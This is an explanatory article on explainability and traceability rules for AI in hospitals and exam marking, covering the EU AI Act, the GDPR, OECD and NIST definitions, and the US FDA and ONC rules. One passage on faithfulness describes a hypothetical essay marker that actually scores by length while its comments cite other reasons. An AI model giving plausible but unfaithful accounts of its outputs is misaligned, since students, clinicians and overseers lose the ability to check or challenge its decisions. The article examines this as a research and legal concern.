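# Explainability and traceability requirements for AI in education and healthcare

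## What do explainability and traceability mean?

Explainability and traceability are properties that laws, regulators and professional bodies call for in artificial intelligence (AI) systems used in medicine and education. A system is explainable to the degree that a person can learn, in terms they understand, why it gave a particular output. It is traceable to the degree that an investigator can afterwards reconstruct the data, model version, inputs, outputs and human actions behind a decision. Hospitals use AI to read scans and flag patients in danger, and exam bodies and universities use it to mark work or sort applications. These institutions owe their patients and students reasons, and they may have to show later what they did. Explainability and traceability are separate requirements, but they are easy to confuse because official documents tend to call for them together, often under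 the heading of transparency.

Two invented cases illustrate the difference between explainability and traceability. In the first, a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The model takes vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic record and recalculates the risk every fifteen minutes. At 03:10 it gives a patient on a surgical ward a score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above the hospital's alarm threshold of 0.60, so the nurse receives an alert and calls the doctor. The doctor examines the patient, attributes the fast pulse to pain after the operation, and dismisses the alert, but by noon the patient is in intensive care.

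An explanation would give the reason the model produced 0.71. Perhaps the patient's lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, had doubled since the evening while the blood pressure fell. A trace would record which version of the model was running that night and whether it had the lactate value the laboratory first reported or the laboratory's 05:00 correction. It would also record who opened the alert, who overrode it, and what reason they entered.

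In the second case, an exam board uses a model to mark essays out of 30. One student gets 17, two marks short of what a university required. An explanation would give the reasons the essay earned 17 rather than 19. A trace would show which version of the model and of the marking scheme the board used, whether the scanner had dropped a page, and whether an examiner looked at the essay or changed the mark.

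A system can have either explainability or traceability without the other. If the hospital has kept everything, an engineer can load the same version of the model, enter the values from 03:10 and get 0.71 again. But if the model is a neural network, which combines its inputs through millions of numerical weights learned from past cases, the engineer may still not know why the result was 0.71. A smaller hospital might instead use a scoring rule printed on a card: two points for a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 100, one for a breathing rate above 22, and one for a temperature above 38.3 °C. Staff call the doctor at three points. Any nurse can explain any score, but if nobody writes the readings down, nobody can find out the next morning what the score was or whether anyone worked it out.

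The exam board can end up in a worse position than either hospital. Its marks come with a clear paragraph of feedback, but the supplier replaced the model in July and kept no copy of the old one. When the student appeals in August, the board cannot reproduce the mark of 17 or check whether the feedback reflects how the model reached it. An explanation after the event depends on a trace because it requires access to the model and inputs that were used.

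### Where the official definitions differ

Transparency is the wider duty to disclose that AI is in use, what it is for, how its developers built it and how well it works. *Transparency and Explainability*, a course page from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, describes two senses of the word. People can see through a transparent object, while a transparent process is open to inspection and free from secrets. A readable model fits the first sense, and a well-kept log fits the second. This partly explains why committees have sorted the terms so differently.

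The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by independent experts, make transparency one of seven requirements and divide it into traceability, explanations adapted to their audience, and communication, which means that people should know they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. The guidelines treat traceability as a means to transparency. They place auditability, which means that someone can assess the algorithms, data and design, under accountability. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, also groups traceability with explainability in its preamble.

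The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, treats explainability and traceability separately in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Principle 1.3 covers transparency and explainability. Traceability was originally part of the principle on robustness, security and safety, but a 2024 revision moved it to the principle on accountability. There it covers datasets, processes and decisions throughout the system's life, so that people can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries. The wording on traceability is also stronger. Developers and users should "ensure traceability" as far as context and the state of the art allow, but they need to give the factors or logic behind an output only "where feasible and useful". The Recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

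The OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, gives one reason for the softer wording. To make some systems explainable, developers might have to reduce the number of variables to what a human can follow, which could make the systems less accurate. Under the commentary, transparency also does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. For the OECD, the main purpose of explainability is to let people who are adversely affected by an outcome challenge it.

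The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides these concepts differently again in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide that it is now revising. In the framework, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the output means to the user. For the sepsis alert, "what" is the score and the alarm at 03:10, "how" is the way the network combined its inputs, and "why" is how a doctor at the bedside should interpret the score of 0.71. The family's question about why the system gave this score therefore falls under interpretability for NIST and under explainability for the OECD. NIST has no separate heading for traceability, but its description of transparency includes much of the same material, from training data to who made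 which decisions after deployment.

NIST's definitions have also changed. In a draft from two years earlier, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether an output is enough to judge compliance, explainability to whether people can easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability to whether the output helps anyone make a meaningful decision.

ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines explainability more plainly, as a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, uses the same wording. Under this definition, an explanation gives the reasons for a decision but is not an argument that the decision was the best one, so the exam board can fully explain a mark of 17 even if that mark is wrong.

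A hospital or school that buys an "interpretable" or "transparent" system should therefore ask the seller whose definition is in play.

### Who asks, and what they need

The same score or mark raises different questions for different people.

| Who asks | What they want to know | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or family | Why did staff act, or fail to act? Was my record correct? | A plain explanation of one score, and a trace of who saw it |
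| Student | Why this mark, and is an appeal worth making? | An explanation of one mark, and a record of any human review |
| Clinician | Should I act on this score in the next few minutes? | A short explanation to check against the patient |
| Teacher | Is the mark right, and what should the student do next? | An explanation in the terms of the marking scheme |
| Auditor | Did the system run as documented? Do its errors fall on one group? | Logs of many cases, and an account of the whole model |
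| Regulator | Is the model fit for use, and what has changed since approval? | Records of data, tests and versions, and an account of the whole model |
| Court | What happened on that date, and was the reason given the real one? | A full trace of one decision, and an explanation that survives testing |

No single document will serve all of these readers. A doctor at 03:10 has time to read two lines, while a court may want every version number. The NIST framework recommends tailoring descriptions to the user's role, knowledge and skill, much as the European experts did.

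Even for one reader, an explanation can cover different things. The OECD commentary suggests several options, including the main factors in a decision, the factors that settled it, and the reason a similar-looking case came out differently. For example, the main factor in the student's mark might be the quality of the argument, while the factor that settled it was a penalty for exceeding the word limit, without which the mark would have been 19. A student deciding whether to appeal needs to know about the penalty. If a classmate with a similar essay got 21, an explanation of why the marks differed may be even more useful.

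### One output or the whole model

The table mixes questions about a single output with questions about a model in general. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, uses the standard terms for this distinction. A local explanation concerns an individual prediction ("This patient's lactate doubled"), and a global explanation concerns the model's overall behaviour ("Across the hospital, scores depend mostly on lactate and breathing rate").

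It is risky to infer the reason for a single output from a model's overall behaviour, or the reverse. A patient whose lactate nobody measured may get a high score for a reason that hardly matters across the hospital. Conversely, the exam board could read a thousand explanations of individual marks, each naming the two or three largest factors, and never notice that scanned handwriting scores half a mark lower than typed text for every candidate. A regulator and the student with 17 would both want to know this, but an explanation of that one essay is unlikely to mention it.

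How an explanation is produced also matters. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its computation directly, so its rule serves as the explanation for every result. The laminated card is an example. A patient with a systolic pressure of 92, a breathing rate of 26 and a temperature of 37.4 °C scores 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, and the nurse calls the doctor. At a pressure of 104, the same patient would have scored 1.

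The neural network is opaque, so its developers add a post hoc explanation, which a separate step produces after the model has given its output. Often this is a feature attribution, a number for each input that is supposed to show how much it pushed the output up or down, such as +0.30 for lactate and +0.05 for age. For an image, it is a heatmap that colours the regions that supposedly mattered. A language model can also give stated reasons, an account of its own answer in ordinary language, including any step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Palikhe and colleagues class these separately from post hoc methods because they come from the prompt and not from a later analysis. In each case, the reader receives an explanation alongside the output and has to ask how well it matches the computation that produced the output.

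### Plausible and faithful explanations

The vocabulary for discussing explainability owes much to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a short opinion paper on AI systems that process language. Building on earlier work, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. Many researchers had treated the two as the same, often without saying which they meant.

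Suppose the essay-marking model has learned from old scripts that long essays earn high marks, and now marks almost entirely by length. It gives an essay 17, with the comment "The argument is clear, but the second paragraph offers no evidence." The teacher checks and agrees, and the student accepts the mark. Then a suspicious examiner tries two changes. She replaces some of the assertion in the second paragraph with good evidence of the same length, and the mark stays at 17. She restores the original paragraph and adds 200 words of padding at the end, and the mark rises to 21. The comment described the essay accurately but did not explain the mark. A faithful explanation would have said that the essay was too short, which the teacher would have found absurd but the exam board most needed to know.

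Such comments can arise when developers train a component to write explanations by showing it explanations that people wrote. The component learns what people find fitting, but nothing in the training ties its explanations to the model's actual process. Jacovi and Goldberg were most worried about cases with legal consequences. They imagined a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case. That seems right for the student as well, because she might have appealed if she had been given no explanation.

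The teacher can't detect the problem by reading the explanation more carefully, either. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, people would already have to understand the model, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. A survey that asks doctors whether explanations are sensible therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, no matter how expert the doctors are.

Better decisions by users also don't prove that an explanation reflects how a system works. Jacovi and Goldberg described an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. Usefulness is therefore a separate quality. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language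 Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists it as "utility", alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

The suspicious examiner's approach is closer to a real check. It usually takes the form of an ablation test, which removes whatever the explanation cites to see whether the output changes. This test also has a weakness, since it tends to treat each part of the input as contributing independently. In the sepsis model, a fast pulse might matter a lot when the patient has a fever and not at all otherwise, in which case no single number can correctly describe the pulse's contribution.

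Jacovi and Goldberg argued that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be verified like any other. A card with three lines is clearly interpretable, but a rule with four hundred lines may not be, even if each line is readable.

They also doubted that anyone would ever find a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so for some inputs it will not match the model's behavior. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. An explanation of the sepsis model might be faithful enough for adults with complete laboratory results but not for patients with half the values missing. The OECD asks for the factors that "led to" an output, and ISO/IEC asks for the factors that influence it. Read literally, both official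 definitions require faithfulness, but neither supplies a test for it.

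## What must be explained and recorded under European law?

In this section, the hospital and the exam board from the earlier examples are both in the EU, so two EU laws apply to the sepsis score and the essay mark. The AI Act regulates AI systems much like products such as lifts and toys, and places duties on both those who sell them and those who use them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose data a computer processes, and has given them rights over automated decisions since 2018. The AI Act's main duties for schools and hospitals begin only in December 2027, so until then anyone who wants an explanation must rely mostly on the GDPR.

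### Which systems count as high-risk?

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few outright. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an overview of the law for education technology, notes that since February 2025 nobody may use AI to infer students' emotions in educational institutions except for medical or safety reasons. Most other systems face few new duties or none, although people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot. Nearly all of the Act's duties on records and explanations apply to high-risk systems, which fall between these two groups. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or places it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. The company that supplied the essay marker is a provider, and the exam board is a deployer.

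One way for a system to become high-risk is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text, which names four uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school, university or training course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone will receive or can access
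- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

The essay marker evaluates learning outcomes. The board can't avoid the high-risk label by having an examiner approve each mark, because under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) only the system's intended purpose counts, and human involvement doesn't change it. The supplier can't avoid the label by splitting the marker into several modules either, because the draft treats them as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

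Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but must document its assessment and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which broadly means using their personal data to evaluate them automatically.

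The European Commission has published draft examples for education, and European Commission's *Essential Services* does the same for health and public benefits.

| System | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marks exams that count towards a final grade | High-risk | It affects the student's final evaluation |
| Averages marks that teachers have already given | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
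| Assigns pupils to schools by address, siblings and capacity | High-risk, with no exemption possible | It profiles pupils |
| Watches candidates for cheating during an exam | High-risk | It monitors behaviour in a test |
| Confirms or denies an invigilator's suspicion of cheating | Exempt | Improves a finished human activity |
| Checks homework for plagiarism | Outside the use for monitoring tests | Students did the work unsupervised |
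| Ranks patients in an emergency department without clinical assessment | High-risk | It sets priorities in emergency triage |
| Estimates healing time to plan the use of beds | Outside the emergency use | The Act does not list this purpose |

The invigilator example is hard to accept. The invigilator notices that a student keeps looking away from the screen, and the system reports that the student's keystrokes are consistent with cheating. The invigilator's suspicion is not a finished activity in any ordinary sense, and the report might turn it into an accusation. If the final guidelines keep this example, that student will have fewer rights than one whom the software flagged on its own.

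Annex III also covers some health uses. It includes systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to decide whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. Under the Commission's draft, high-risk systems include those that allocate limited hours of home care and those that check eligibility for breast screening before sending invitations. The annex also covers AI used to sort emergency calls and emergency patients, and AI that health insurers use to assess an individual's risk or set a premium.

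Medical devices usually become high-risk through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. The European Commission emphasises in its draft that the system must be a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that the product must also need a conformity assessment by an independent body. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The sepsis model is meant to bring a doctor to the bedside, so it would almost certainly be a high-risk device.

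### What do providers and deployers have to record?

Article 11, reproduced in full in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, including the general logic of the system, the main design choices, the training data and the test results. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The documentation is for regulators and the bodies that assess products, and Article 11 gives students and patients no right to see it.

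Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the aim is "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The article does not list reconstructing a single decision for the person it affected among these purposes.

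The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A comparable minimum for the sepsis model would include the lactate value, the model version and the name of whoever dismissed the alert. Article 12 sets no such minimum for hospitals or exam boards, so a system could arguably comply and still omit some of what an investigator would need.

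Article 26, which appears in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for logs that the provider controls. Six months is enough for a student who sits an exam in June and appeals in August, but much less useful to a family that sues a hospital two years later. However, the "appropriate" period may be longer in a hospital, and national rules on medical records may require more.

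None of these articles expressly requires a provider to keep a working copy of a model it has replaced. The essay marker's supplier might therefore have complied with all of them when it discarded the old version in July.

The exam board would have more to do if it had built the marker from a general-purpose chatbot. Under Article 25, an organisation that repurposes a system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including documentation. The chatbot's developer normally has to help by providing information and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The board might then have to document a model it knows little about.

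### What must staff be able to understand?

Article 13 is the Act's main provision on making outputs understandable to deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They may be able to do this without knowing what caused the output. Suppose the sepsis model's manual states that about seven in ten patients with a score near 0.71 went on to develop sepsis. That helps the doctor interpret the score, but doesn't explain why this patient received it.

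Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If a system has no such capabilities, the provider has nothing to describe. The article therefore doesn't clearly require providers to build an explanation function, provided that deployers can interpret and use the output in some other way.

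Article 13 requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and the word "correct" does bear on faithfulness. If the essay marker's manual presents the comments as the reasons for the marks, when essay length almost entirely determines the marks, the manual is incorrect and the supplier has a legal problem. But the requirement applies to the manual, not directly to each comment the system produces. Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, with metrics, but does not require the same for the accuracy of its explanations.

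Article 14 covers human oversight and requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, "correctly interpret" its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 14 contains no test of whether the interpretation tools are faithful. A regulator could still reasonably argue that a plausible but unfaithful comment prevents this kind of oversight, because a teacher who agrees with the comment believes she has checked the mark when she has only checked the comment. The oversight provisions also have limits in the sepsis case, where the doctor was free to override the alert, as Article 14 requires, and did so wrongly.

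### Who can demand an explanation?

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, deployers must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

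The student who received 17 has a good claim to an explanation under Article 86, because she lost a university place over two marks. An examiner's approval of the mark would not remove this right, since the article also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. The board would have to tell her whether the model proposed the mark and what the examiner did with that proposal.

It is less clear how much she would learn about the model. Article 86 refers to the main elements of the decision and does not mention how the system computed its output. The Commission may have been realistic, since its own overview, *AI Act*, acknowledges that it is "often not possible to find out why" a system made a decision. Even so, if length determined the mark, an account that omits length surely omits the main element, so on that reading the article requires some faithfulness. However, the board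 could pass on the supplier's comment about the second paragraph in good faith, and Article 86 does not require anyone to check it.

In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, proposes a more practical standard, which is that these explanations should enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. The comment on the student's essay would not meet this standard, because it would lead her to defend her second paragraph instead of contesting the use of length.

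The patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because that article covers only the systems in Annex III, and the sepsis model is high-risk under Annex I. The same limit applies to deployers' duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and to public bodies' duty to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. So the AI Act doesn't require the hospital to tell the patient that the sepsis model exists or to explain the score.

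This can produce odd results. An emergency department might use one program to order the queue without any clinical assessment, and another to judge from patients' symptoms who is likely to be seriously ill. The first is simpler, but it is in Annex III, so its patients can ask for an explanation. The second is a medical device, and its patients may have no such right, even though it may have more influence over their care. The Commission's draft is unclear about this overlap. One paragraph implies that a triage device can fall under both annexes, while two later paragraphs place devices in Annex I and only other triage tools in Annex III. If the final guidelines allow a triage device to fall under both, the patients it assesses could request an explanation under Article 86. The sepsis model would probably fall outside Article 86 either way, because it monitors patients already on a surgical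 ward and does not sort emergency arrivals.

### When do the duties begin?

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The student's right to an explanation depends on the Annex III classification, so she probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

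Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, notes that high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption creates an incentive to buy early and keep the design unchanged. For example, a private school could buy an essay-marking system in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties, provided that the supplier does not change its design significantly.

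A shortage of technical standards caused the delay. The Act sets general goals and relies on European standards to turn them into specifications, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of August 2025, and in April 2026 the Commission described the work as still under way. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are being developed. The standards matter a good deal for explanations because one would expect them to specify what "sufficiently transparent" means for a sepsis model and whether anyone has to test its explanations.

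The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of such support. The law firm guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (A&O Shearman, 2026) reports that the final Regulation replaced this link with fixed delays. The duties will now begin on the new dates even if the standards are late again. The classification guidelines are also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish its draft until 19 May. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (Secure Privacy).

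Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus made changes "more cosmetic than real" and bought Brussels more time. She objects that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the delay did not fix this. A critic who wanted stronger explanations could also object that the delay left the Act's problems unfixed. The Omnibus simplified documentation for smaller companies but did not change the provisions on explanation, Articles 13 and 86, including their vague parts. Providers have sixteen more months to prepare for duties whose meaning remains unsettled.

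Medical devices may yet move from Section A of Annex I to Section B, as the Commission proposed in December 2025 as part of a revision of the device rules. The Act's requirements apply to products in Section B only through the law for their own sector. The Omnibus doesn't appear to have made this change. A&O Shearman's list of the laws it amended includes the AI Act and the regulations on aviation safety and machinery, but not the device regulations. Pressure for simpler rules continues. *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that a panel in Barcelona called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products. If devices did move to Section B, the sepsis model's maker would have to look to device law for its duties on logs and interpretable outputs. The patient would still have no right under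 Article 86.

### What does data protection law already require?

The GDPR applies alongside the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), people who face such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

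In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee glance at every result. The case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), involved a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned down a loan applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and maintained that the lender had made the decision.

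The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the duty to explain the logic behind the score would fall on the lender, which does not know it, and not on the agency that does.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court specified what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling people how far different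 data would have changed the result might be one acceptable approach.

The word "actually" brings this ruling closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in the AI Act. An explanation fails if it describes a process the company's system did not use, even if the customer finds it convincing. The Court's suggestion about different data resembles the suspicious examiner's method of changing the essay and watching the mark. But even a true statement of this kind can mislead. Suppose better spelling would have raised the student's mark from 17 to 18, while 200 words of padding would have raised it to 21. The board could mention only the spelling, and she would not learn that length mattered far more. The Court set no procedure for choosing which changes to report or for checking the explanation.

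The ruling also limits trade secrecy as a defence. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests in that case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The supplier of an essay-marking system may still persuade an authority to keep some details confidential, but it can't make that decision itself.

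If no examiner looked at the student's essay, the *SCHUFA* reasoning fits her case well, with the exam board in place of the credit agency and the university that turned her down in place of the lender. The board would need a legal basis for marking automatically, and it would have to give her meaningful information now, not just from December 2027. Ideally, the board would tell her that the model marks almost entirely by length and that another 200 words would have earned her 21. But it would need the old model to work this out, and the supplier no longer has it.

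If an examiner read the essay and genuinely decided the mark, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. The student could still request a copy of her answers and the examiner's comments, which the Court recognised as personal data in *Nowak* (C-434/16) in 2017. She would have to wait until Article 86 of the AI Act applies to request an explanation of the model's part in the decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, interprets that article as relevant only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. Together, the two laws should eventually cover both automated marks and marks that an examiner gives with AI's help, as long as the system is high-risk.

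The patient's position is weaker. The doctor examined her and rejected the alert, so the decision was not solely automated and did not draw strongly on the score. She can ask the hospital for her data, including the score of 0.71 and the laboratory values in her record. She has no clear right to the logic behind the score under the GDPR, and Article 86 does not help her either.

Her case might be stronger if the score had been 0.55, below the alarm threshold, because no alert would have gone out and no doctor would have come. A lawyer could argue that the system had made an automated decision with serious consequences. Because it used health data, the GDPR would allow such a decision only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. The hospital would reply that nurses were still observing her as usual and that the model could only add a warning.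 Both *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned credit, and neither settles whether a missing alert counts as a decision.

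## What do the United States and other countries require?

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, so an American hospital with the same sepsis model would have to follow narrower rules. Two federal agencies have addressed explanations directly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does not regulate some software if clinicians can check the basis for its advice. The government's health records office made suppliers describe their predictive tools in detail, but in October 2026 it decided to drop that requirement. Neither agency deals with schools, so American students depend mostly on state law.

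### How an explanation can keep software out of device regulation

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on it. FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and then, as Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) records, replaced the revision on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it tells developers how FDA intends to apply the law. Software for clinical decisions is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

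1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from instruments, or patterns in those signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

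Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device. So is software that gives this kind of advice to patients or their carers, however well it explains the advice. Only the fourth criterion concerns explainability, and it works differently from anything in the EU AI Act. FDA does not forbid opaque models or require explanations for them. A manufacturer can sell a neural network that nobody can explain if it satisfies FDA that the device is safe and effective. Under the fourth criterion, a good explanation may spare the manufacturer from having to show this.

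According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends for the fourth criterion that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the clinician should see relevant patient information, including what is and isn't known. For the patient on the surgical ward, that could mean showing that her lactate had doubled, or that the laboratory had not yet confirmed the value.

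Most of these recommendations concern the model in general and would not explain this patient's 0.71. The patient-specific information is more useful, but FDA does not recommend testing whether the facts on the screen are the ones that produced the model's recommendation. A developer whose explanation is plausible but unfaithful might therefore qualify for the exemption, and would then avoid the regulator best placed to discover the problem.

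Developers, by contrast, have complained about having to disclose too much. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the disclosures FDA seemed to want in 2022 as "virtually impossible to meet". It was unclear how a company could disclose enough for a clinician to confirm an output without revealing proprietary information.

### What did FDA relax in 2026?

The clearest relaxation is in the third criterion. In 2022, FDA expected exempt software to offer a clinician several options because it considered a single answer too close to an instruction. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the new version more explicitly permits a single recommendation. FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software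 meets the other criteria.

FDA previously held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has moved this limit to the fourth criterion because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation, but its overall approach is the same. FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", and a commentary in the National Law Review found at least one passage in the guidance that still applies the limit under the third criterion, perhaps by oversight.

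FDA will also consider how automated the software is. This factor and urgency both reflect a concern about automation bias, the subject of Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A doctor with two minutes is more likely than one with an hour to accept a recommendation without comparing it with the patient's notes, even if the screen displays a full explanation. Moving urgency to the fourth criterion therefore makes some sense, because doctors need time to review an explanation.

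The sepsis model would probably be a device. It might fail the first criterion because it repeatedly analyses vital signs, some of which may come straight from a monitor. It probably meets the second and third, although a bare risk score does not clearly count as a "recommendation". The fourth is a problem because the network's reasoning is opaque and the alert is meant to make someone act quickly. FDA's 2022 guidance gave software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device.

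If the smaller hospital programmed the three lines of its scoring card into the record system to alert nurses at three points, FDA could still treat the program as a device. The basis for the alert is easy to review, but the decision is just as urgent. Explainability is necessary for the exemption, but it may not be enough in urgent care.

Covington also notes that the guidance does not address AI specifically. FDA applies the same four criteria to a neural network as to simple arithmetic, so developers of opaque models must work out for themselves what would count as a reviewable basis.

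### What was the federal model card rule?

For almost two years, federal rules have required many predictive tools in American hospitals to have a model card, a standard summary of a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), introduced the requirement. ONC certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but most want it because hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals used certified technology, according to HHS (2023).

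Certified software had needed some decision-support features since 2012. According to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025), these included a way to see the source or citation behind a recommendation. A citation works for a reminder based on a published guideline, but a model trained on patient records has no single article to cite. ONC replaced the requirement in its HTI-1 rule, which it finalised in December 2023 and which took effect for these tools on 1 January 2025.

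HTI-1 broadly defined a predictive tool as technology that derives relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* gives sepsis risk as an example and notes that large language models used to support decisions would probably also count. Developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each tool they supplied. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen, by drilling down, or through a link.

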